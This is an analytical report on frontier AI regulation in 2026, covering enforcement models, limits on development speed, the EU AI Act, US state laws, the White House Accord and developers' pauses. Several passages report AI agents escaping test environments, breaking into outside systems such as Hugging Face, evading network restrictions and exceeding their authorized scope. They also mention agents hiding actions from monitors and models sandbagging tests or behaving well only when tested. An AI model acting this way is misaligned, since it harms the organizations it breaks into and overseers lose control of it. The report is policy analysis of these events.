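In March 2026, FTC chairman Ferguson warned that the US economy would be in "serious trouble" if the country fell behind in AI (Vasant, 2026, *FTC chairman warns of 'serious trouble' if US doesn't dominate AI space*). A government that believes this would expect stopping a leading developer to harm the economy.

Suppose a developer's work is worth 100 a year to the state in economic growth and defense, and its violation adds 30 a year in expected harm. By shutting the developer down, the state would lose 100 to prevent 30 in harm, so the threat isn't credible. If other developers could quickly take over 80% of the work, the state would lose only 20 and would be willing to carry out the shutdown. Competition between developers can therefore make it easier to discipline any one of them, even though it tends to speed up the race. This advantage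 disappears if all the developers break the same rule, because no compliant developer is left to take over the work.

A regulator's threats are more credible when the penalties are smaller. Bova and colleagues think it is very difficult to exclude a company from a market where it is well established, and note that Microsoft still operates in the markets where it faced competition cases. They suggest slowing offenders down with extra security checks and requirements, while keeping closure available for truly reckless conduct. Governments can sometimes act even against companies they value. For example, the US export control directive on Anthropic's models restricted one of the country's leading developers, although it did not halt the models' development.

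The agency that makes the threat may also not be free to carry it out. Lima-Strong (2026), in *Transcript*, reports that Democratic senators criticized President Trump's dismissal of the FTC's Democratic commissioners and questioned the remaining leaders about their commitment to independent enforcement. Officials who could lose their jobs for pursuing a favored company risk far more than the expense of an inspection. Independence from the president removes that risk, but it doesn't protect an agency from capture by industry, and it leaves voters with less power to correct it.

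Not every agency wants the job, either. FTC Chair Ferguson told lawmakers in April 2026 that the FTC should not be an overarching AI regulator (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*). An agency that takes on frontier AI will be blamed if it fails to prevent a disaster and may get little credit if none happens.

### Can public expertise keep up?

Testing frontier models takes staff and large amounts of computing power, and Alalawi and colleagues note that public bodies have to compete with AI developers for both. In their model with watchful users, a regulator with funding of 4 can sustain enforcement at a cost of 0.5. If the cost doubled every year and the funding stayed the same, enforcement would stop being worthwhile after three years. An arrangement could thus fail because AI capability grew, even if the law and everyone's intentions stayed the same.

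Alalawi and colleagues recommend that governments subsidize promising outside evaluators and build their own ability to assess large AI systems, as Britain has done with its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Private auditors can share the work, but a government still needs its own expertise, because under a vigilant incentive it has to discover violations that the auditors missed. If it can't, the scheme turns into a flat payment, and auditors earn more by being careless.

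The more the government pays auditors, the smaller the share of missed violations it needs to uncover. When companies adapt to their auditor, a careful auditor paid 1.2 is left with 0.2, while a careless one keeps the full 1.2 unless the government finds out what it missed. Careful auditing is therefore more profitable only if the government uncovers more than 83% of missed violations. At a payment of 4, that threshold falls to 25%. A government can partly make up for limited expertise by paying auditors more, but in Bova and colleagues' model, high payments also lead auditors to slow down companies whose risks society would prefer to accept.

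## Which rules help, and which make matters worse?

Even a capable and independent regulator can choose a rule that blocks useful work or makes AI less safe. Whether a rule helps depends largely on how dangerous the technology is and who would suffer from an accident, and regulators usually have to act before they know either.

### Punishing carelessness or broken promises

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models two developers racing for a large prize. A careful developer moves at speed 1 and a careless one at a higher speed, s. A careless winner has a disaster with probability p and then loses all its earnings. Over time, developers copy whichever approach earns more. The table gives average earnings per round for s = 1.5, scaled so that two careful developers earn 50 each. It leaves out minor costs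 and sales along the way.

| Risk of disaster | Each developer, both careful | A careless developer against a careful one | Each developer, both careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 120 | 60 |
| 60% | 50 | 60 | 30 |
| 90% | 50 | 15 | 7.5 |

A careful developer earns nothing against a careless one, because it loses the race. At a 20% risk, both developers are better off being careless, because the extra speed outweighs the danger. At 60%, both would be better off being careful, but carelessness still spreads. At 90%, careful behavior spreads on its own.

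The low-risk range ends at p = 1 − 1/s, or 33% here, where two careless developers earn as much as two careful ones. The high-risk range begins at p = 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%, where a careful developer and a careless one earn the same against a rival that is equally likely to be either. A regulator needs to step in only between these limits.

Suppose careful developers can slow a careless rival, for example by reporting its misconduct or refusing to share research. If doing so cuts the rival's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's own from 1 to 0.7, the punisher wins the race, even when the risk is low and both would have earned more by being careless. A regulator that slows every careless developer has the same effect. To punish carelessness only in the middle range, it would have to know both the risk and the speed advantage, and there is little evidence about either while a technology is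 new.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes punishing only developers that break a safety pledge. Before the race, each of two developers can offer to sign the pledge, which takes effect if both sign. At a 20% risk, developers decline to sign, and nobody punishes them for moving fast. At 60%, two signatories earn 50 each, while a developer that refuses earns only 30 because those willing to sign are careless towards it in return. Signing therefore spreads where it is useful, and the regulator doesn't need to know the risk. If punishment is ineffective, however, some developers sign and then cheat.

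The model measures outcomes by what the developers earn. If a disaster at the 20% risk level also did outsiders harm worth more than two thirds of the prize, society would be better off with careful developers, but the developers would still decline the pledge. A voluntary pledge therefore suits risks that fall mainly on the companies taking them, but it is a poor defense against a catastrophe, because the developers most willing to risk other people's lives can refuse to sign.

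Rewarding careful developers is another way to avoid over-regulation. In the 2020 model, a reward that speeds up careful developers doesn't suppress useful risk-taking when the risk is low, though punishment usually reduces carelessness more when the risk is in the middle range. Han and colleagues suggest using rewards while the risk is unclear and strong penalties once regulators can tell that it is high.

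### Regulating the wrong company

For many AI products, one company develops a general model and a specialist company adapts it for a field such as medicine. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) ask which of the two a safety standard should cover.

In the model, the regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist, or both. The two companies then agree on how to divide the revenue. The developer chooses how safe to make the general model, and the specialist decides how much safety to add. Customers pay more for a safer product. Either company can withdraw, in which case both earn nothing.

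Suppose the companies share revenue equally, each unit of final safety brings in 1, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, a company bears the whole cost of its own work but gets only half the revenue from it, so each stops after adding 0.25. The model's formulas give these results for different standards:

| Minimum safety standard | Safety of the general model | Safety of the final product | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
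|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.38 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.60 for the specialist only | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The standard of 0.38 makes the final product less safe, even though the product already exceeded 0.38 without it. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.38 alone if necessary, so it can stop spending on safety and leave the specialist to pay for all that remains. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard for the specialist backfires in this way for any division of revenue that gives both companies a share. A stricter standard of 0.60 improves safety, but the developer adds only enough to keep the specialist from quitting.

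Standards for both companies double the product's safety and raise both profits. The companies can't achieve this by promising each other more safety. If the developer built a model with a safety level of 0.50, the specialist would earn the most by stopping at 0.75, and the developer's profit would fall to 0.125. Regulation acts as a commitment device, binding the companies to promises they would otherwise be tempted to break. Companies could therefore have an honest reason to ask for it.

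Laufer and colleagues also simulate companies that invest in both performance and safety. Suitable standards for both companies can again leave each better off. If work on safety makes work on performance cheaper, both companies exceed the minimum and improve performance. If the two kinds of work interfere with each other, companies invest less in performance.

These gains depend on customers paying for safety. If customers didn't, unregulated companies in the model would spend nothing on safety, so a weak standard couldn't reduce it and a strict one would only cost the companies money. The results therefore apply better to the reliability of a medical assistant than to harms to people who aren't customers.

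### Waiting, testing and liability

Regulators can also slow the adoption of a technology until they know more about its dangers. The economist Joshua Gans summarizes Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) as showing that adoption is gradual when society learns about the risks over time. But Gans himself found in 2025 that faster adoption is generally better when people learn about the risks from adoption itself.

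Whether knowledge comes from study or from use matters because waiting means forgoing a technology's benefits. Suppose a technology is worth 10 a year but has a 20% chance of doing 100 worth of irreversible harm. If a year of study would reveal the danger, waiting gives up 10 and avoids an expected loss of 20. If only use would reveal it, waiting a year gives up 10 without revealing the danger. A trial in a tenth of the market would then be better, as long as the harm is also a tenth as large. That might be true of faulty medical advice, but a model that escaped during a small trial could do the full damage.

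Liability lets companies release products but makes them pay for any harm. Its effect depends on how likely the company thinks harm is. Suppose a release is worth 50 to a developer and could do 1,000 worth of harm. A regulator that puts the risk at 10% expects 100 in harm and would rather stop the release. A developer that puts the risk at 1% expects to pay only 10, so it goes ahead. According to Gan's summary, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) finds that taxes also fall short when developers disagree about the risk.

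Compulsory testing before release can settle some of these disagreements, but only for harms that the tests can find. Liability can cover the harms the tests miss, provided the company can afford to pay. The two work better together than alone, though neither is much use against a disaster during development.

Regulators may not know how a developer will learn about the dangers, and the developer has little incentive to report its findings honestly. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule that does best in the worst case. In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), that rule is a fixed tax on risky research combined with a hard limit on experiments. In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), it is a speed limit that adapts as evidence comes in.

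### How to limit speed

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, offers several ways to turn a speed limit into law. The simplest is a temporary pause in which companies use all their computing power, or compute, to serve customers. Auditors would only have to check that no compute goes into training. Companies could still prepare training data for later, and their staff could keep finding more efficient methods, so the AI Futures Project treats a pause as a stopgap.

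A longer-lasting rule would limit research compute by reserving, for example, 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research. Auditors would have to check who the customers are and what they are doing, because a company could otherwise supply compute to a friendly firm that generates training data and sends it back. The AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customer data.

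Safety research is harder to check, because much of it also makes models more capable. The proposed solution is to require companies to publish the code and results. A company that disguised capability research as safety work would then be funding discoveries its rivals could use. But companies might also keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less relevant to their real models. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a safety share of about 5% and raising it once the publication rules work.

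A limit on compute is harder for a government to abuse than a judgment about risk, because the same percentage applies to everyone. A company might bribe officials to overlook a violation, but the compute records would make this easier to expose. The regulator would also need to test models' capabilities to see whether the limit was working. Companies might train their models to do badly on these tests, although auditors could look for signs of this in the training records.

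Another option is to let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. This would delay when a model could sabotage the training of its successor, and the public might see new models before companies used them for research. The regulator would have to know which models each company was using, and auditors would have to decide what counts as research. If the rule exempted safety work, a company could describe ordinary research as safety testing. Officials could also grant exemptions to companies they favored.

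A risk ceiling targets the danger more directly. Outside assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing an irreversible AI takeover, and the government would require the company to stay below a limit, such as 1% a month. By comparison, US aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Each AI company would submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its work is acceptably safe. A company with a strong case could keep developing quickly, and it would have a reason to withdraw a misbehaving model or choose a safer but less efficient design.

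Nobody can measure this risk the way they measure compute. A company could win approval with a persuasive safety case and a model that behaves well only during tests. It could also keep its risk low this month while neglecting the research it will need for much stronger models. The AI Futures Project considers a good version of this system ideal, but also the most vulnerable to a malicious government. Officials could use assessors to punish a company they disliked, and the bias would be hard to prove.

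### Fixing the risk or fixing the delay

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) tests these rules in the same scenario Gan uses for competing developers, with an 18-month takeoff period and a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Here a single company follows whatever rule the regulator sets. The regulator wants to keep the monthly hazard below 4.9%, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. It also wants to delay progress by no more than 12 months, because a foreign rival might otherwise catch up.

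It may be impossible to meet both the hazard ceiling and the deadline. Without new safety knowledge, the hazard from the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research would have to halve it almost six times. At the productivity Gan assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months even if all compute goes to safety, so the halvings would take 17.2 of the company's 30 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy can meet both goals.

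At 69% of the assumed productivity, one policy is certain to work. The company spends a year only on safety research and then follows its original development path. Because compute quadruples during that year, development then needs an eighth of the company's compute instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%. Customers get no service until month 30 and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

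A ceiling limits the danger but lets the delay vary. If safety research were half as productive as assumed, Gan's version of the ceiling would delay development by 25 months instead of 12. Limits on compute and research models fix the delay but let the danger vary. The table shows how each rule changes the chance of catastrophe, in percentage points. The last column covers ten assumptions about how safety research works, with each rule adjusted to suit them.

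| Rule | If safety research achieves nothing | Range across ten assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on research compute | +5.4 | −71 to −15 |
| Lag on research models | +16.8 | −36 to +12 |
| 12-month pause | −4.7 if it starts at once | −68 to −21 with extra safety work |
| Risk ceiling | Company can't finish without breaking it | −74 to +24 |

Slowing down can increase the danger because the company spends longer operating risky models. The lag does worst when safety research fails, because it causes most of its delay near the end, when the models are most dangerous. An early pause helps slightly even when safety research fails, because compute keeps growing during the pause and the company later passes through the dangerous stages faster. This assumes that moving through those stages faster isn't itself dangerous, which the AI Futures Project doubts for a long international pause.

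The AI Futures Project wants most of the delay to come late, when more capable AI can help with safety research. In Gan's baseline, an early delay is better. A 12-month safety pause at the start reduces the risk from 75% to 15%, and no later start does better. If safety research becomes three times as productive during the takeoff period and half of what researchers learn early goes out of date, the best start moves to month 9.2. Waiting until then gives a 27% risk instead of 30%, which is a small improvement given that the government has nine more months to change its mind.

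These results have the same caveats as Gan's model of competing developers, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. Gan also assumes that companies obey and that regulators can measure the hazard. Under those favorable assumptions, limits on compute still look more dependable than a ceiling. A ceiling does best when safety research is productive and the assessors are good.

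### Legal objections

The AI Futures Project believes the US government could require companies to slow down now, but concedes that some of its proposals may need approval from Congress. A new agency with the power to require audits might need its own law. Without one, companies could cite *West Virginia v. EPA*, a 2022 case in which the Supreme Court held that agencies need clear authorization from Congress to make decisions of vast economic and political significance. Deciding how an entire industry may use its compute would probably be such a decision.

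A company forced to publish its code could demand compensation, because the Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Under the same ruling, the claim is weaker if the company knew the disclosure rules before handing over its data, which is a reason to write such rules early. US courts can also overturn agency decisions they find arbitrary. A company accused of exceeding a 1% risk ceiling could dispute the assessors' estimate, while a company accused of exceeding a limit on research compute would have less to dispute.

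### The case against limiting development

Opponents of any limit can point out that delay also harms people. Even under the cheapest of Gan's policies that develop safety first, customers lose about half the value of AI services over two years and 4.1% over five, at the assumed productivity. These figures exclude any benefits that people outside the market would get from earlier medical or scientific advances. Gan also cites work by Trammell and Aschenbrenner showing that faster technological progress can reduce total risk when the current state of technology isn't safe.

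If the danger is small, as in Han and colleagues' low-risk range, limits mostly destroy value. Even the AI Futures Project's staff disagree about whether an aggressive slowdown today would be clearly good or roughly neutral. They agree on starting the slowdown when AI can fully automate software engineering, which their median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030, and on testing milder limits before then.

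The objections are strongest against rules that slow companies down without producing any safety research. A government could instead require more safety research without limiting the pace of development. In Gan's model of safety spending, a requirement that takes 11.5% of the value of customers' services during the takeoff period does almost as well as the best rule Gan tested that also slows capability research. In the version where full speed carries a 25% risk of catastrophe, the requirement lowers that risk to 14%. Eventually, slowing research becomes the less harmful way to reduce the risk further, because each additional cut to customer services hurts more than the last.

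## What arrangement have governments and developers reached so far?

As of December 2026, the main rules for frontier developers in Europe and the United States mostly require or encourage them to assess their most dangerous models, write down their precautions and report what goes wrong. None of these rules limits how fast developers may advance. The arrangement has four parts.

| | Who can see inside a developer | Who can stop it | What a breach costs | Which rivals it binds |
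|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The EU's AI Office, through formal requests for information | The European Commission, within the EU market | Up to 3% of a year's sales | All that sell the most powerful models in the EU |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | State officials and the public, through published plans and incident reports; outside auditors in Illinois | Nobody | In California and New York, at most $1 million for a first violation | All above a size threshold |
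| White House Accord | An auditor hired by the company, and its own board | Only the company | Nothing | The six signatories |
| Existing US federal powers | The FTC, by subpoena | The government, in part, through export controls | Whatever a lawsuit produces | Any company, one case at a time |

### Europe and the models that escaped

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks they pose. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce this. Article 93 also allows the Commission to make a developer restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. The maximum fine is 3% of yearly sales, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. That is about eleven days' sales. In the inspection game, a violation worth a month's sales would be profitable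 unless the developer had at least a 74% chance of being caught and fined, even if it also lost the gain when caught.

The first cases involved models that companies were still testing. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic's models also reached the internet from evaluations and entered outside systems without permission. Infosecurity Magazine counts four such cases.

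Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews, as cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that the office's requests cover security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies, because it exempts research. A Commission official told reporters that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). On that reading, a developer is responsible under the Act for poor containment only after it fails. Bloomberg's unnamed sources suggest a broader reading, in which the incidents could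 count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. OpenAI may have another defense, since its agents attacked Hugging Face about three weeks before the AI Office's enforcement powers began.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing their replies. Proceedings could worsen relations with the United States, whose president has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. The first real test of Europe's powers will therefore be whether the Commission uses them despite that risk.

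### State laws with no power to stop a model

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require developers to write a safety framework, publish it (often with redactions), assess their models for dangerous abilities and take steps to prevent catastrophes. New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, while California's deadlines depend on severity, according to CSIS. New York's law does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to the legal site Mondaq.

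None of the three laws lets officials shut a model down. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, included shutdown provisions, but the governor vetoed it in 2024 and later bills left them out. The first version of New York's bill required outside evaluation, but lawmakers removed the requirement after fierce opposition. California's legislators added such a requirement in July 2025 and later removed it, while Illinois kept its requirement. CSIS concludes that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did became law.

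The fines are small. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with annual sales of $50 billion takes in $1 million about every ten minutes, so the fines alone won't deter it. Publishing companies' written plans may matter more, because employees, journalists and customers can compare a company's conduct with its plan.

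The laws also set high thresholds for catastrophe, such as more than 50 or 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. No AI break-in reported in 2026 came near that scale. A developer could argue that its framework doesn't have to prevent such break-ins, even though they suggest that its containment is weak.

The EU's rules cover more models and a wider range of harms than any of the state laws. Complying with either system doesn't put a developer at a competitive disadvantage, partly because its competitors are covered too and partly because the rules require little that would slow anyone down.

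### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a one-page voluntary agreement that President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for all AI. The companies committed to four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment
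2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them too
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The first layer specifically covers models that hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways, so it addresses the summer's incidents more directly than the state laws do. It also applies during training, when European regulators find it hardest to intervene.

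But the accord has no penalties and names no agency to supervise it, as the National Law Review points out. It doesn't define an independent auditor, or specify what the auditor must test or what the board must do when the auditor finds a serious problem. Companies don't have to publish the results, so the public may have to take their word that they passed. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

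Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

On 3 December, the signatories met administration officials and agreed on several dates, according to a White House statement reported by the broadcaster CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce how it will put its internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and its board committee "will aim" to have met to review compliance.

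These deadlines make it easier to check whether companies are following the accord, for example by seeing whether they have hired an auditor by December 31. But a company could meet every deadline without its models becoming any safer, because the deadlines concern only teams, meetings and documents. Companies must also hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so a company could choose its auditor and then write the standards that the auditor will apply.

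### What Washington can already do

The federal government has some power over developers without a new law. The FTC can sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and in October it sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each was more than 50 pages long and demanded records of safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC also intends to question senior executives under oath. This gives the government far more access than the accord does, but only after incidents have happened and only to two companies.

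The FTC's authority could give the accord some force. If a company advertised that it followed the accord but had never hired an auditor, the FTC could argue that the company had deceived its customers. But this threat also gives companies a reason to promise as little as possible.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has also suggested that developers should be liable if agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests go on to hack someone. At the same time, he helps lead the White House's new Super Intelligence Force (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026), which is meant to keep the United States ahead in AI, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). He is investigating two of the companies on which that lead depends.

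Jay Clayton, the task force's head and director of national intelligence, has used firmer language than the accord's. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of AI that hacks websites (MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026)). He is considering compulsory incident reports. His recommendations are due on 1 February 2027, 120 days after 4 October and one day after the accord's last deadline.

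Mandatory reporting would help only with incidents that developers notice. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on the 16th of that month, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's technical report. PYMNTS reports that some of the organizations that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into never noticed. Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during tests between May and August. By late October, after reviewing its models' past activity, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized actions by its agents. A reporting law would therefore also have to require developers to keep and search records of what their agents do.

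The Justice Department has its own task force, announced on 5 November. It is meant to coordinate AI prosecutions, prevent misuse by foreign states and criminals, and advise on rules that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

### What Congress might add

The FRONTIER Act is the federal bill that would change the arrangement most. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and would require incident reports, independent audits and regular safety assessments. The commerce secretary could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This would fill the largest gap in the American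 rules by letting the government stop a developer, even when the public never sees the model.

OpenAI has also asked for compulsory oversight, but without giving the government power to block a model. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, should evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes, but if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI would also require companies to report serious incidents "involving deployed models". That wording seems to leave out models still being tested, like those involved in the break-in at Hugging Face a month after OpenAI published the proposal in June.

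Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and an exit poll found that AI and data centers mattered a lot to more than half of voters. The Democrats hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). They would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a presidential veto if everyone voted, so a law that Trump opposes is unlikely before 2029. Mandatory incident reporting has the best prospects, because the FRONTIER Act includes a version of it and both Clayton's task force and OpenAI favor one.

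### Why did developers pause?

The companies' conduct is evidence of how far they will restrain themselves. Anthropic's safety policy once promised to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

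Models of voluntary pacing would predict this change, since pausing alone makes a company safer only if it has a lead. The change also shows that a promise is weak when the company that made it can rewrite it. But the old promise may not have affected Anthropic's behavior much, since the company still paused some of its work six months after the change.

That pause followed the break-ins. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI had announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra*, it also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

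OpenAI paused work again after an agent in training got around network restrictions on 20 September and reached an outside chatbot. This time the pause covered training and other tool-using work on its most capable models. OpenAI cut off internet access, had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed on 1 October (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)). Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

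The pauses have several possible explanations, and each would make future restraint depend on something different:

- OpenAI and Anthropic may have feared the danger itself. An agent that can escape from a test could also damage the company's own systems. OpenAI's September pause covered internal work that customers never see, which fits this explanation. If it is right, the companies would pause again whatever the law said.
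- They may have feared lawsuits. Another break-in would have been harder to excuse after the first, and the FTC had begun its investigation over the summer. Restraint would then last only as long as someone might sue.
- They may have been protecting their reputations. Few businesses would want to buy an agent known for exceeding its instructions, which could explain why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra even without any concern for the public.
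- They may have hoped to avoid regulation by showing that they could control themselves. In that case, restraint would weaken once the threat of regulation had passed.

The public evidence isn't enough to tell which of these motives applied, and several could have applied at once. It does show that a frontier developer will give up some speed and at least one product launch without a regulator ordering it to. In the simplest racing models, no developer would do that when the shared cost is low.

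OpenAI and Anthropic paused in the same summer, but this doesn't show that developers would slow down together, because each had just had incidents of its own and may not have been responding to the other. The pauses were also short. OpenAI's September pause lasted at most eleven days, about 3% of the twelve-month delay in Gan's calculations of pacing rules. Nobody yet knows whether a developer would pause long enough to fall behind its competitors.

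Each company also judged for itself when to resume. METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. OpenAI reported on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October. If its rivals didn't know before that report, they learned of the restart three weeks late. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a delay like that makes it harder for firms to hold each other to a pause.

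### Calls to slow down

The strongest calls for restraint have come from inside the industry. More than a thousand employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic followed with the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in each company, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and Elon Musk of xAI posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI.

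Anthropic and OpenAI have since acted on the first step, which they could take without slowing down. The other two steps would slow them down, and neither company can take them alone. Coordination between rivals may break competition law, and Ferguson has already objected to an exemption. The response to Amodei's essay is therefore good evidence that the leading developers will accept more scrutiny, but it provides little evidence about whether they would accept a slower pace.

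Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry doesn't need a general slowdown. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. He argues that each company can judge when to wait. That might work for a flaw that mainly threatens the company's own customers, but it works less well for a danger that everyone shares.

Zuckerberg's position also matters to the companies that want to slow down, because they need some confidence that their rivals will join them, and Meta has said it sees no need. If Meta's models were well behind the frontier, the other companies could perhaps slow down without it. Otherwise they would need a law that applied to Meta too.

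Trump has ruled out such a law for now, saying in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He regards AI as vital to national interests, and foreign competition makes that position harder to change. But in a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, and eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control (CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

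OpenAI's position falls in between. In its June proposal, it argues that democratic governments, not any single company, should decide the pace of AI. But the testing body it proposes could only inform that decision. Another part of government would need the power to act on CAISI's findings, and OpenAI doesn't say which.

### Could voluntary standards become law?

Defenders of the accord argue that the technology changes too quickly for detailed rules. A law that specified how to build a safe model might soon be out of date, while a duty to have effective controls and let outsiders test them could last much longer. The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. California, New York and Illinois have already done this with safety frameworks, which companies first published voluntarily.

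Critics can draw the opposite lesson from the same history, because the states turned existing company practice into law but mostly dropped provisions that companies opposed, such as shutdown powers and compulsory audits. If Congress writes the accord into law in the same way, companies might still be allowed to choose their own auditors and keep the results private. Until then, a company that ignores the accord faces no legal penalty. The accord may also make stronger rules seem less urgent.

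Both outcomes are possible, and much depends on how a federal law would treat stricter state laws. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, published an outline of a revised version that lets stricter state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. If the federal requirements were weak, states could still impose stricter ones under the revised version, but the original could prevent them from doing so.

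Technology companies have a reasonable case for a single set of rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, argues that conflicting state laws cost small businesses the most and could drive some services out of a state. OpenAI also wants federal law to replace state laws on frontier safety, but it wants the federal law to require annual independent audits. Of the three states, only Illinois requires them now. Congress could therefore pass a national law that is stricter than most of the state laws it replaces.

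The administration has tried to limit state rules without waiting for Congress. In July, the FTC sought comments on a proposed statement that federal law overrides state AI laws that conflict with it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no power to override state laws. The Justice Department and xAI had also sued over Colorado's AI law, and the state replaced it with a milder one before any court ruled (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)).

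States that lost the right to add rules could also be unable to respond to new dangers. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objects to a proposal to override state laws for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at a debate in December, as reported by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. In Gan's scenario of an unrestrained race, the whole takeoff lasts 18 months.

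## What did nuclear arms control need in order to last?

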